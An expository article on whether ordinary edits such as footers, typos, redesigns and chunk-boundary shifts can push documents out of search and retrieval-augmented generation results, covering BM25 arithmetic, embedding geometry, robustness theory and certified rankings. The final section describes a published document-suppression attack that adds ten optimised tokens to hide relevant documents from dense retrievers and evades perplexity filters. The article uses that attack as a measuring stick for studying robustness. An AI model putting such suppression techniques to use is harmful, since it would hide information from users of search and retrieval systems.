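# Can ordinary document edits hide a page from search? The robustness of retrieval to benign changes

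## How an edit can change where a document ranks

Information retrieval is the task of finding the few texts in a large collection that are relevant to a query. Search engines do this for people, and many AI systems do it too. A chatbot, for example, may fetch a handful of passages before answering a question and base its answer on them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In both cases, a retriever scores every document in the collection against the query and returns the k highest-scoring ones, where k might be 10 or 50. Much of the score depends on the document's text, so an edit can change the score even if the editor didn't intend it to. If the score falls far enough, the document no longer appears in the results.

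Some people edit pages to change where they rank. A site owner may add keywords to move a page up, or an attacker may add a few odd words to push somebody else's page down. Most edits have other purposes, such as fixing typos, adding footers, redesigning templates or converting files to another format. Retrieval is robust to these benign changes to the extent that search results stay the same after them. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an attack that hides documents by adding a few words, and suggested that harmless edits might accidentally have similar effects. Judging that suggestion requires knowing how a page becomes a search result.

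### From page to index

A search engine starts processing a web page well before scoring it. Google's guide for site owners divides search into crawling (programs download pages), indexing (Google analyses the pages and stores the information in a database) and serving (Google matches queries against that database). Not all pages make it through each stage. During the crawl, Google also runs the page's JavaScript, as a browser would, because scripts often load text that Google might otherwise miss.

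An edit can first affect a page's ranking during text extraction. Moving a paragraph into a script or turning a table into an image may change the text the search engine extracts, even though the page looks the same to a reader. Google also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so an edit that makes two pages more alike could, in principle, make one of them lose its place in the results.

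Next, many systems cut the text into chunks, passages of limited length that the retriever scores one by one. Length is usually measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Chunking can greatly improve retrieval. In *Azure AI Search*, a post about the Microsoft search service of that name, Alec Berntson (2023) looked at questions whose answer lay deep in a document. The top 50 results held 28.7% of the good material when the system represented each document by its first 4,096 tokens, and 51.4% when it used chunks of 512 tokens.

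The simplest chunker splits a document by token count. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) defines fixed-token chunking by position, so that with K tokens per chunk, the first chunk holds tokens 1 to K and the second holds K + 1 to 2K. Adding a 30-token notice at the top of the page changes every later chunk, which gains 30 tokens at its start and loses 30 at its end. A sentence that was in one chunk may now be split across two. Overlap between chunks reduces this problem. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a developer guide to the company's search service, gives a default of 800 tokens per chunk with 400 shared between neighbours, so any passage of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk wherever the boundaries fall.

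Bian, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, measured how much of a revised document a system would have to process again because its chunks no longer matched the previous version byte for byte. Across 120 pairs of adjacent revisions of Chinese and English Wikipedia articles, the share was 57–68% with fixed-size chunks and 38–56% with a chunker that splits at paragraphs first. These shares don't measure harm to ranking, since a changed chunk may score almost the same as before. Berntson's figures suggest that the placement of chunk boundaries matters only modestly on average. The top 50 results held 40.9% of the good material when 512-token chunks broke anywhere, 42.4% when they respected sentence boundaries, and 43.9% with a quarter of each chunk overlapping. An individual document could still lose badly without it showing in these averages.

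Different retrievers then process the chunks in different ways. A word-based retriever keeps an index that lists, for each word, the documents that contain it and how often it appears in each. A dense retriever uses a model to turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Many deployed systems run both and merge the two rankings.

### Scoring by shared words

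The standard word-based score is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still in everyday use. For a query q and a document d it adds up one contribution for each query word t:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl))

Here tf is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d in words, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF(t) gives rarer words more weight and equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain t. As the textbook page *Okapi BM25* explains, the constant k1 sets how much repetition counts, from 0, where only the word's presence matters, to large values, which come close to using the raw count. The constant b sets how much the score is corrected for document length, from 0 for no correction to 1 for full correction. Usually k1 is between 1.2 and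 2, and b is about 0.75.

With k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75, a query word that occurs 3 times in a 100-word document, the average length for its collection, contributes 3 × 2.2 / (3 + 1.2) = 1.57 times the word's rarity weight. Suppose a redesign adds 100 words of menu labels, a cookie notice and links to related articles, none of which contain the query word. The document is now twice the average length, so the length term rises from 1 to 1.75 and the contribution falls to 3 × 2.2 / (3 + 2.1) = 1.29 times the rarity weight. The page loses about 18% of its score for that word, even though the text of the article has not changed.

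The loss is larger when the word occurs less often in the document. It is 29% with one occurrence and 7% with ten. The loss also depends on what happens to the other pages. If every page in the collection gains the same 100 words, the average length rises to 200 and a page of average length scores as before. But if the word occurs three times in each page, a page that had 50 words still loses about 6% and one that had 300 gains nearly 18%, so even a uniform template change can change the ranking.

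A typo reduces the number of times a query word is counted in a document. If the word appears three times, misspelling it once cuts its contribution to the score from 1.57 to 1.38 times its rarity weight. If the word appears only once, misspelling it removes the contribution altogether, unless the system corrects spelling.

### Scoring by embeddings

A dense retriever does not need shared words. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 has no word in common with the question and gets a similarity of 65%, while a sentence about eating a moon cake gets 28%. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the query's embedding **q** and the document's embedding **d**:

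cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ × ‖**d**‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This formula does not include the number of words in the document. Page furniture can still affect the embedding, because the model computes the embedding from the whole chunk and added text can pull it towards that text's subject. Li and colleagues describe some models that form the embedding as a weighted sum over all the tokens and others that take it from the model's internal state at the last token. In a last-token model, adding a line at the end changes the position the embedding is taken from. Berntson's tests are consistent with dilution, since the share of good material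 in the top 50 fell from 42.4% with 512 tokens per embedding to 34.9% with 8,191. However, the longer chunks held more real content, not more furniture. One can calculate a footer's effect on a BM25 score by hand, but finding its effect in a dense retriever requires running the model.

### The cutoff and the margin

A retriever returns only the k highest-scoring documents, so an edit that lowers a document's score hides it only if the document falls below this top-k cutoff. OpenAI's service returns 10 results by default and 50 at most. A document's margin is the gap between its score and the score of the highest-scoring document that misses the cutoff. If the other scores stay the same, an edit removes the document from the results if and only if it lowers the document's score by more than the margin.

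Suppose the query in the BM25 example is a single word with a rarity weight of 5, roughly the weight of a word that occurs in one document out of 150. The page furniture lowers the page's score from 7.86 to 6.47, a loss of 1.39. If the best excluded document scores 6.00, the margin is 1.86 and the page stays in the results, perhaps a few places lower. If the best excluded document scores 7.00, the margin is 0.86 and the page drops out of the results. Where a system returns chunks, a document stays in the results as long as one of its chunks does.

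Margins vary with the collection and the query. In a sample response in Microsoft's overview of search relevance, the second to fifth results score between 2.47 and 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. *Embedding Surgery* (2026) describes a method for correcting rankings by shifting the stored embeddings of documents, and the shifts were typically below 0.05. Both hint that neighbours in a ranking often have similar scores, though neither measures margins at a cutoff. Some systems also apply a minimum score, which OpenAI's service lets developers set. A page that falls below the minimum can drop out of the results even if no other page overtakes it.

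Many systems add a second stage. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard pipeline, in which the retriever narrows the collection to a list of candidates and a reranker, a slower but more accurate model, reorders them. If the first stage missed an ideal document, Berntson writes, the second "can't fix that". According to Microsoft's *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*, only the top 50 results go on to that service's reranker, which cannot rerun the query over the whole collection. This reranker also has a length limit. It takes up to 2,000 tokens per document and ignores the rest, so new text near the top can push useful text past the limit.

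A document that drops out of the results can be recovered only by another retrieval. In a system that combines word-based and dense retrieval, a document missing from one ranking may still appear in the other. Microsoft also offers a preview mode in which a language model can trigger a second search when the first looks inadequate.

Researchers usually summarise retrieval quality with two measures. Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the top k, averaged over queries. nDCG@k gives more credit to higher ranks. It starts from

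DCG@k = Σ (2^g − 1) / log2(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k,

where g is the relevance grade of the document at rank i, and divides the total by the value that a perfect ordering would get. Take a query with one relevant document. If the document slips from first place to third, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.5 while Recall@10 stays at 1. If it slips to eleventh, both are 0. Zhao and colleagues note that recall is the more common measure for retrievers and nDCG for the final ranking. A fall out of the results is above all a matter of recall.

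### Which edits are benign, and what is in question

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that "similar effects may arise from benign or unintended document edits in the real world", and in their impact statement they list benign edits, formatting changes and content updates as possible causes. However, their experiments cover only deliberate attacks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested retrievers against five kinds of natural variation in queries, such as two swapped words, but it also tested document changes only as attacks.

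Here, a benign edit is a change that isn't meant to affect rank and that leaves the document's meaning and usefulness intact. A deliberate edit is made to raise or lower a document's rank. A relevant document is suppressed when it falls below the top-k cutoff for queries that used to return it. The suppression is accidental when a benign edit or ordinary text processing causes it without anyone intending it.

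Content updates don't fit well in Li and colleagues' list, because some of them should change a page's ranking. If an editor deletes the paragraph that answered a query, or a shop replaces last year's price list with this year's, the page should rank differently for some queries. Content updates belong in the same group as footers and typos only if they leave the answer to the query intact.

A change in retrieval score does not show whether an edit is benign or changes a document's meaning. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite single passages so that a document supported the opposite of its original claim. For example, a child's white blood cell count that "will return to normal" became one that "often remains elevated". They built about 63,000 pairs of original and rewritten documents. Where the rewrite changed less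 than 2% of the text, the median change in score was 0.01 for one dense retriever and 0.00 for another, and the two scored the original higher in only 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25 scored the original higher in 84%. Reversing a document's meaning can therefore leave its dense score almost unchanged, while adding a meaningless footer reduces a word's contribution to BM25 by 18%, so a reader has to judge from the document whether an edit is benign. The result is also mild evidence that small edits in general barely change dense scores, though a median does not show the worst cases, and even a change of 0.01 can alter the ranking of documents with nearly equal scores.

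The suggestion that harmless edits hide pages combines three questions. The first is whether a benign edit can ever suppress a document. The arithmetic above shows that it can under BM25, where adding 100 words of boilerplate is enough to overcome a margin of 0.86. One well-documented case would show the same for a dense retriever.

How often an edit pushes a document out of the top k is harder to determine, because it depends on which edits people make and how wide the score margins are. The natural measure is the exit rate, which is the share of query-document pairs in the top k before an edit that fall outside it afterwards. Recall@k can miss these exits, since another relevant document may take the open place and keep recall the same.

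Adding a cookie notice probably harms a page's rank less per word than a deliberate attack does, because an attacker searches for the words that do the most damage. But Li and colleagues added only ten tokens to each document in their main experiments, and a site redesign can add hundreds to every page at once, so its total effect could be as large.

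## What theory predicts about small changes

Theory relates the size and direction of a change to the margin it must overcome to push a page out of search results. This explains how a retriever can be easy to attack and still remain stable under most accidental changes. However, no theorem gives the rate at which ordinary edits push pages out of the results.

### Robustness and stability

*Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) gave the first formal analysis of how changes to documents affect a ranking. It studied functions that score a document from a list of numbers called features, such as how often the query's words occur in it. For a fixed query, let **d** be a document's features and f(**d**) its score. An edit turns **d** into **d** + **v**. The size of the edit is the length of **v**, written ‖**v**‖, not the number of words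 changed.

Pointwise robustness is the size of the smallest change that alters a document's score. Goren and colleagues write it for an increase, and the same reasoning covers a decrease:

ρ_point(f; **d**) = min ‖**v**‖ such that f(**d** + **v**) > f(**d**)

Pairwise robustness is the size of the smallest change that swaps two documents. If **d₁** scores at least as high as **d₂**, it is

ρ_pair(f; **d₁**, **d₂**) = min ‖**v**‖ such that f(**d₂** + **v**) > f(**d₁**)

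Both definitions look for the most damaging change. Stability instead takes a change as given and limits its effect. A function is stable at level K for the change **v** if, for every document,

|f(**d** + **v**) − f(**d**)| ≤ K × ‖**v**‖

so a lower K means a steadier function.

The difference matters most for linear rankers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results: f(**d**) = **w** · **d** + b. Increasing a feature with a positive weight by ε raises the score by ε times the weight, however small ε is, so the pointwise robustness of every linear ranker is practically zero. A ranker built from decision trees can be more robust by this measure, because a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds. But a tiny change in score may not change a document's rank, so pointwise robustness is a poor measure of what users see.

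The pairwise measure again depends on the margin. A linear score changes fastest when the features move along **w**, at a rate of ‖**w**‖ per unit of length. The smallest change that closes a score gap g between two documents therefore has length g / ‖**w**‖. The same formula applies to pushing a document below the top-k cutoff, with the document's margin in place of g.

A change in any other direction has less effect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |**w** · **v**| is at most ‖**w**‖ × ‖**v**‖, so a linear ranker is stable at level ‖**w**‖. Regularization is a penalty on large weights that developers add during training to stop a model from fitting the quirks of its examples. Stronger regularization makes ‖**w**‖ smaller, so the same edit moves the score less.

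Goren and colleagues add the condition "all else equal", which matters because shrinking the weights can also shrink the score gaps between documents. Halving every weight would halve both K and every gap, so documents would swap places exactly as easily as before. Regularization makes rankings steadier only if it shrinks the weights proportionally more than the gaps. RankSVM, the linear ranker in their experiments, has some protection against shrinking gaps because its training penalises any pair in which the more relevant document leads by less than 1.

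Under a linear ranker, when two documents change by **v₁** and **v₂**, the gap between their scores changes by at most ‖**w**‖ × ‖**v₂** − **v₁**‖. Identical changes cancel out, so a new site template that added the same amounts to every page's features would not change the order of those pages. This does not hold for BM25, because it adjusts scores for document length.

For nonlinear rankers, Goren and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that functions with lower variance produce steadier rankings. A function has low variance if training it on a different sample of data would change it little.

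### A test on competing students

Goren and colleagues tested these ideas on documents from a competition in an information retrieval course. For each of 31 queries, five or six students wrote texts of up to 150 words and revised them over eight rounds. They earned bonus marks for ranking high, and after each round they saw the ranking and their rivals' texts. The researchers then ranked each round's documents with two rankers of their own, RankSVM and the tree-based LambdaMART, and compared each round's ranking with the next.

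| Change from one round to the next | RankSVM | LambdaMART |
|---|---|---|
| Share of document pairs that swapped places | 0.264 | 0.343 |
| Share of rankings with a new top document | 0.401 | 0.599 |
| Rank-biased overlap (1 = identical rankings) | 0.703 | 0.613 |

RankSVM was steadier than LambdaMART on every measure, including versions that give less weight to swaps after large edits, and all the differences were statistically significant. Its nDCG@5 was also slightly higher, at 0.854 against 0.837, though that difference could be chance.

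Stronger regularization also went with steadier rankings within each type of ranker. For LambdaMART, the rank correlation between the size of the model (more trees and leaves mean weaker regularization) and the share of swapped pairs was 0.73. For RankSVM, where a larger ‖**w**‖ means weaker regularization, the correlation between ‖**w**‖ and swapped pairs was only 0.33 across all the trained models. It became high after models with ‖**w**‖ of 15 or more, which the sampling had over-represented, were excluded. Too much regularization can make results worse, however. On a large web collection, RankSVM's results improved as ‖**w**‖ grew to about 5 and got worse beyond that.

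The students edited their documents to rank higher, but the formal analysis does not depend on motive, so its formulas apply equally to a corrected typo. The percentages do not carry over to ordinary edits, because the students could rewrite their whole text and because a swap among five rivals is different from a fall out of the top 10 of a large collection. The comparison may also put LambdaMART at a slight disadvantage, since a LambdaMART model ranked the original competition and the students were aiming their edits at a ranker of that kind.

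### Why a random change does less than a chosen one

An attacker who knows a linear ranker moves a document's features straight along **w**. In a space with many dimensions, a random change is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to **w**. This is because the squared components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction in d dimensions, each squared component averages 1/d, so the typical component along **w** is about 1/√d. With 1,024 dimensions, a random change moves the score about 1/32 as far as the worst change of the same size.

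Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. For a linear classifier whose inputs have d dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest chosen change to alter the decision. The same holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is nearly flat around the input. They also considered an attacker who looks for the worst change but can change the input only within m randomly chosen dimensions. The factor is then √(d/m), so an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times the minimum. In tests on four combinations of image classifier and dataset, the measured values were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extended the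 analysis to less uniform disturbances, including rounding errors and noise that affects only a few dimensions.

The relation also runs from random errors to attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered a linear model that makes errors at a rate μ when random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every dimension of its input. The distance from the clean input to the nearest error is then

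distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a small colour image, which has 3,072 dimensions, is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. The image classifiers they tested came close to this line. An attack that succeeds with a tiny change is therefore what one would expect of a model that makes occasional mistakes in heavy noise, and it needs no special flaw in the model.

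This gives some support to Li and colleagues' inference from attacks to harmless edits, since random noise and deliberate attacks can reach the same errors. But under the formula, the error rate depends heavily on the size of the ordinary changes. If the nearest error stays 0.23 away and σ falls from 0.1 to 0.04, the error rate drops from 1% to about three in a billion.

Ordinary processing can also do far more damage than random noise of a similar size. Ford and colleagues found that an image classifier correctly labelled 57% of pictures with strong random noise, but only 10% of JPEG-compressed versions of such noisy pictures, which people can hardly tell from the uncompressed ones. Nobody had designed the compression to fool the model. This was an unusually striking case and it concerns images, but it shows that not every unintended change can be treated as random noise.

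### A worked example with embeddings

For a fixed query, a dense retriever that uses embeddings of length 1 is a linear ranker. It scores a document as **q** · **d**, with the query's embedding **q** as the weights. Because **q** has length 1, the stability level is 1, so the score can't change by more than the distance the document's embedding **d** moves.

Suppose a document has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the query and a margin of 0.02, and an edit turns its embedding through an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. The new score is

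0.62 × cos 0.1 + 0.785 × sin 0.1 × t

Here 0.785 is √(1 − 0.62²), and t measures the direction of the shift, from 1 (straight towards the query) to −1 (straight away from it).

In the worst direction, the score falls by about 0.08 to 0.539, a loss four times the margin. An attacker with full control over the direction could remove the document with an angle of only 0.025.

If the shift is in a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, t averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.031. The average loss is then about 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.0025. The margin is nearly seven standard deviations above the average loss, so the document practically never drops out.

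Now suppose that real edits shift embeddings no further than before, but only within 20 dimensions that include the direction towards the query. The average loss stays at 0.003, but the standard deviation grows to about 0.017. Roughly one edit in six then lowers the document's score by more than the margin, while about 43% raise it. If the 20 dimensions were chosen at random instead, even the worst shift within them would lower the score by only about 0.014, and the document would stay in the results, in line with the √(d/m) rule.

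The angle matters as much as the direction. With the same starting score and margin, the results for other angles are as follows.

| Angle of shift | Cosine between old and new embedding | Loss in worst direction | Average loss, random direction | Edits that remove the document, 1,024 dimensions | Edits that remove the document, 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.001 | almost none | 1% |
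| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.08 | 0.003 | almost none | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.17 | 0.012 | 6% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.955 | 0.26 | 0.028 | 86% | 56% |

At an angle of 0.3, even shifts in random directions usually remove the document from the results. Embeddings of length 1 lie on a sphere, so a document that starts close to the query loses similarity, on average, when its embedding moves in a random direction. The √d rule omits this loss because it assumes a nearly flat boundary. Under that rule, random shifts would become dangerous at an angle of about 0.8, but the average loss reaches the margin at about 0.25. High dimension therefore protects a document against small random shifts but not moderate ones.

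### How far real edits move an embedding

Some measurements suggest that an angle of 0.1 is reasonable. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) compares the embeddings of sentences before and after small edits, using MiniLM, a compact embedding model. The average cosine was 0.983 for changes in punctuation, 0.956 for spelling variants such as "colour" for "color", 0.828 for synonyms and 0.775 for typos, which correspond to angles from 0.18 to 0.68 radians. But the sample sentences are as short as "He was happy", where one word is a third of the text. The same edit in a chunk of 500 tokens should move the embedding much less.

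Longer texts can shift noticeably too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a 44-word sentence about research grants gave a cosine of 0.98 between the two versions in the SONAR embedding model, an angle of 0.2 radians. What counts as a small edit also varies widely. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models that revised essays without expert feedback shifted the embeddings five to nine times as far when asked for minimal edits as when asked for grammar edits.

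As in Abrishamchian and colleagues' tests, reversing the meaning changed the embedding little. Two affirmative versions of the grant sentence that differed by two words had a lower cosine, 0.96, than the pair with opposite meanings. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses the term "selective sensitivity" for the desired behavior, in which edits that keep the meaning cause small shifts and edits that change it cause large ones. Stability alone is not enough, since a model that gave every text the same embedding would be perfectly stable but useless for search.

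Two findings suggest that most small edits have little effect. Most embedding models are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In 2022 experiments on strings of zeros and ones, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers* found that transformers with random weights are strongly biased towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input symbol changes. *SOL* (2026) found that three widely used families of text embedding models (BGE, GTE and E5) responded much less to small disturbances of the text than the language model GPT-2 Large did, though they did respond to heavy corruption. However, *SOL* compared sets of 5,000 documents, so it would not reveal a few documents whose embeddings changed a lot.

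The average effect of a single change may also understate the effect of a redesign or a file conversion. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues for disturbing all the inputs at once instead of one token at a time. Disturbing them all is closer to what happens when a faulty conversion leaves errors throughout a page.

A tight worst-case limit from text to embedding would show how far a small edit could move a page's embedding, but the available limits are far too loose. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes transformers trained so that their output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their input. That multiple is the counterpart of ‖**w**‖ in a linear ranker. A language model with 145 million parameters and a multiple below 10 reached 21% accuracy at predicting text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model required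 a multiple of 10²⁶⁴. The model's actual sensitivity may be modest, but a limit that large can't rule out large changes in output from small changes in input.

The direction in which a real edit shifts a page mostly has to be measured. A cookie notice probably shifts thousands of pages in the same direction, towards other texts about cookies, and how much this hurts depends on the query. A typo in the one word that linked a page to a query may well shift the page away from that query, while the same typo in an unrelated sentence may barely matter. A model that assumes random directions doesn't capture these differences, and neither does a worst-case model, which assumes that every edit shifts the page in the most harmful direction.

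Margins also need measuring. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) studies when a slight change to a query reshuffles its nearest neighbours. Under the classical condition, search is unstable if the variance of the distances between queries and documents, divided by the square of their mean, goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows. The nearest and farthest documents then become almost equally distant. This condition describes the whole collection in the limit, so it doesn't give the margin at rank 10, but it does show that a crowded ranking can magnify small shifts. For edited queries in image search, *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) separates this magnification from the size of the shift by dividing the change in the ranking by the distance the query's embedding moved.

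Lakshman and colleagues also compared ways to score documents that have several embeddings each. One method finds the closest document embedding for each query embedding and adds up the distances. They proved that this method keeps the search stable under certain conditions, while averaging the distances over all pairs can destroy stability. This difference should also matter for boilerplate such as footers. If a page's other embeddings don't change, an extra embedding for a footer can't increase the distance to the closest match, but it does count toward the average.

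### Guarantees for rankings

Researchers can try to prove that no edit of a certain kind changes a ranking, rather than estimate how often it changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this for synonym swaps in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. They call a ranking certified at K if no document outside the top K can enter the top K, even if an attacker replaces every word in the document with a synonym they choose.

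There are far too many combinations of synonyms to test one by one. Their method, CertDR, scores many copies of each document with random synonym swaps and takes the average, which varies less than a single score. They proved that no permitted swap can raise this average by more than an amount o, which depends on how much the synonym lists of neighbouring words overlap. The ranking is certified if

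(average score at rank K) − (average score at rank K + 1) > largest o among the documents outside the top K

The guarantee therefore again depends on a comparison with a gap at the cutoff, but o grows quickly with length. Scores run from 0 to 1. If each word's list overlapped by 99% with those of its synonyms, o would be 0.44 for a passage of 58 words, the average length in one of the paper's two collections, and almost 1 for a web document of 1,129 words, the average in the other.

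Certificates were therefore rare. With K = 10 and a ranker based on the language model BERT, Wu and colleagues could certify 9.5% of 200 queries on passages and 3.0% on full documents. The averaging also made the results worse, lowering the mean reciprocal rank on full documents (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, counting only the top ten) from 0.443 to 0.364. A missing certificate means only that the method could not rule out a change in the ranking, not that an ordinary synonym swap would cause one.

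These guarantees are a poor fit for accidental suppression. They concern a reranker with 100 candidates, so they don't apply to pages that the retriever has already missed. They cover only synonym swaps, which leave the number of words unchanged, so they exclude added footers, deletions and lost paragraphs. They also show that a document outside the top K can't enter it, but not that an edited page will stay in it. This last limit looks repairable. The same proof, applied to 1 minus the score, shows that no permitted swap can lower a page's average score by more than o, so a page stays in the top K if its lead over the best excluded document exceeds its own o. Wu and colleagues did not count how many pages meet this condition.

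*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the synonym list. It hides random words in copies of each document and averages their scores, on the reasoning that most copies will hide many of the words an attacker changed. The paper reports certificates for 58% of queries at K = 10, with a loss of only 1–2% in ranking quality. However, the proof counts the probability of each hiding pattern twice, which makes its limit on how much an attack can raise the score far too small. Take a ten-word text with five words left visible, and a ranker that gives 1 if a certain word is visible and 0 otherwise. Replacing another word with that one raises the average score by 0.5, but the theorem's limit is 0.002. The 58% can't count as a guarantee without a corrected proof. Like CertDR, the method covers only word replacements that promote documents in a reranker.

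For benign edits, a certificate that covers only a finite list of edits may be more useful. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* computes how far each listed edit moves a text's embedding. If the largest shift is smaller than the document's margin, none of the listed edits can remove the document from the results, whichever direction they move the embedding. With a margin of 0.02, this requires a cosine of at least 0.9998 between the old and new embeddings, which is much closer to 1 than the 0.98 for one added "not". Most edits that fail this test would probably do no harm. Scoring each edited version against the actual queries avoids these false alarms, but the result holds only for the queries tested.

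## Deliberate edits as a yardstick

Deliberate attacks give a standard for judging ordinary edits, which aren't meant to affect ranking. If ten carefully chosen tokens push a fifth of the relevant documents out of the results, ten tokens chosen without regard to ranking should usually push out fewer. Attack studies also show where in a document an edit does the most harm and what harmful text looks like, but only a few also test a random edit of the same size.

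### Ten added tokens

Li and colleagues tested their attack on economics, psychology, biology and robotics questions from BRIGHT, a benchmark that requires retrievers to match questions to documents that answer them only indirectly. Each subject has just over 100 questions and a collection of 50,000 to 62,000 documents, with an average of 3.6 to 8 relevant documents per question. The researchers added ten tokens to the end of every relevant document and left the others unchanged. They chose the tokens using a smaller language model as a stand-in for the target retriever, without knowing that retriever, the questions or the rest of the collection. They then tested the same edited documents on seven retrievers.

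For Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct, average Recall@25 fell from 0.358 to 0.285, a loss of about a fifth. The exit rate was probably at least that high, because some exits may not lower recall. The loss varied by subject, from 11% in biology to 38% in robotics. The other retrievers lost less, measured by average Recall@50. The last column gives the results of a different attack, in which a language model wrote the added text.

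| Retriever | Original documents | Ten chosen tokens added | Text by a language model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 0.442 | 0.375 | 0.494 |
| E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Jina-Embeddings-v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.457 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | 0.462 |
| Embedding-Gemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.459 |
| Granite-Embedding-r2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
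| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.362 |

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was hardly affected. Its loss of 0.004 over 408 questions is equivalent to losing every relevant document for fewer than two of them. Li and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it to withstand added text, but they did not test this. Other kinds of strange text can still affect the model. In *NONSENSE*, Gupta (2026) used each retriever's own scores to search for meaningless strings that it would rank highly. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the median string ranked first in six of seven collections. The two tests differ because Gupta's strings were whole documents meant to rank high. Still, Li and colleagues' tokens may have failed only because they came from another model.

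The attack changed similarity scores only a little. Li and colleagues found that when the tokens had worked on the stand-in model, the document's similarity to the question also fell on the target retriever in 59–80% of cases, depending on the subject. It fell by 0.05 or more in only about 1–8% of the same cases. If such small changes can noticeably reduce a retriever's recall, many relevant documents must have had narrow margins, which would make them vulnerable to benign edits as well.

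### The size and place of the edit

Ten tokens is a larger addition to these documents than it would be to most web pages. The documents average 84 tokens in biology and about 120 in the other three subjects, so the attack made the average document 8–12% longer. Li and colleagues also print part of an edited biology article with more than 7,000 characters, where ten tokens are less than 1% of the text. A breakdown of the results by document length would show how far they apply to full-length pages.

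Attacks that added more than ten tokens did little more damage than those that added ten, so one can't estimate the effect of a 100-token footer by multiplying the effect of ten tokens by ten. At least for dense retrievers, this weakens the argument that a redesign makes up for its less precisely chosen words by adding more of them.

Position mattered more. In tests on Embedding-Gemma-300M, the tokens did the least harm in the middle of a document and much more at the beginning or end. Li and colleagues attribute this to transformers attending more to the start and end of a text. Banners and cookie notices usually come at the start of a page and footers at the end. If a system splits pages into chunks, however, these additions affect only the first and last chunks, unless they shift the boundaries between the others.

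Adding a reranker did not undo the damage. Li and colleagues tried two combinations of retriever and reranker on the four subjects, with 25, 50 and 100 candidates, and nDCG fell in 23 of the 24 comparisons. With 25 candidates, average nDCG over the four subjects fell from 0.144 to 0.132 for one combination and from 0.218 to 0.204 for the other. This is consistent with some documents never reaching the reranker, but the reranker also scored the edited text, so part of the loss may have come from its scores.

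Li and colleagues also checked whether a filter could find the edited documents by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. A filter strict enough to remove the 100 original documents with the highest perplexity would have caught only 3–11% of the edited ones, and no edited document exceeded the highest perplexity in the original collection. The same filter would probably miss a page that had picked up a line of stray code by accident. The added tokens did raise the perplexity of every document, so comparing each one with its previous version would have flagged them all, though it might also flag many harmless edits.

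### What the attack shows about benign edits

Li and colleagues did not test random tokens, an ordinary footer or a formatting change for comparison, so their figures don't separate the harm done by these particular tokens from the harm any ten tokens would do.

One of their other attacks gives a partial answer. It also added tokens chosen with the stand-in model, and its designers knew the question, but it worked much less well than the main attack. On average, it lowered Recall@50 by 1.8 percentage points for Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct (against 6.7 for the main attack), 1.2 for E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct (against 4.2) and 0.2 for SFR-Embedding-Mistral (against 2.3). If tokens from a weak attack lower recall this little, tokens added with no intent to attack probably don't lower it much more. This evidence is indirect, since the tokens in a failed attack are still not random.

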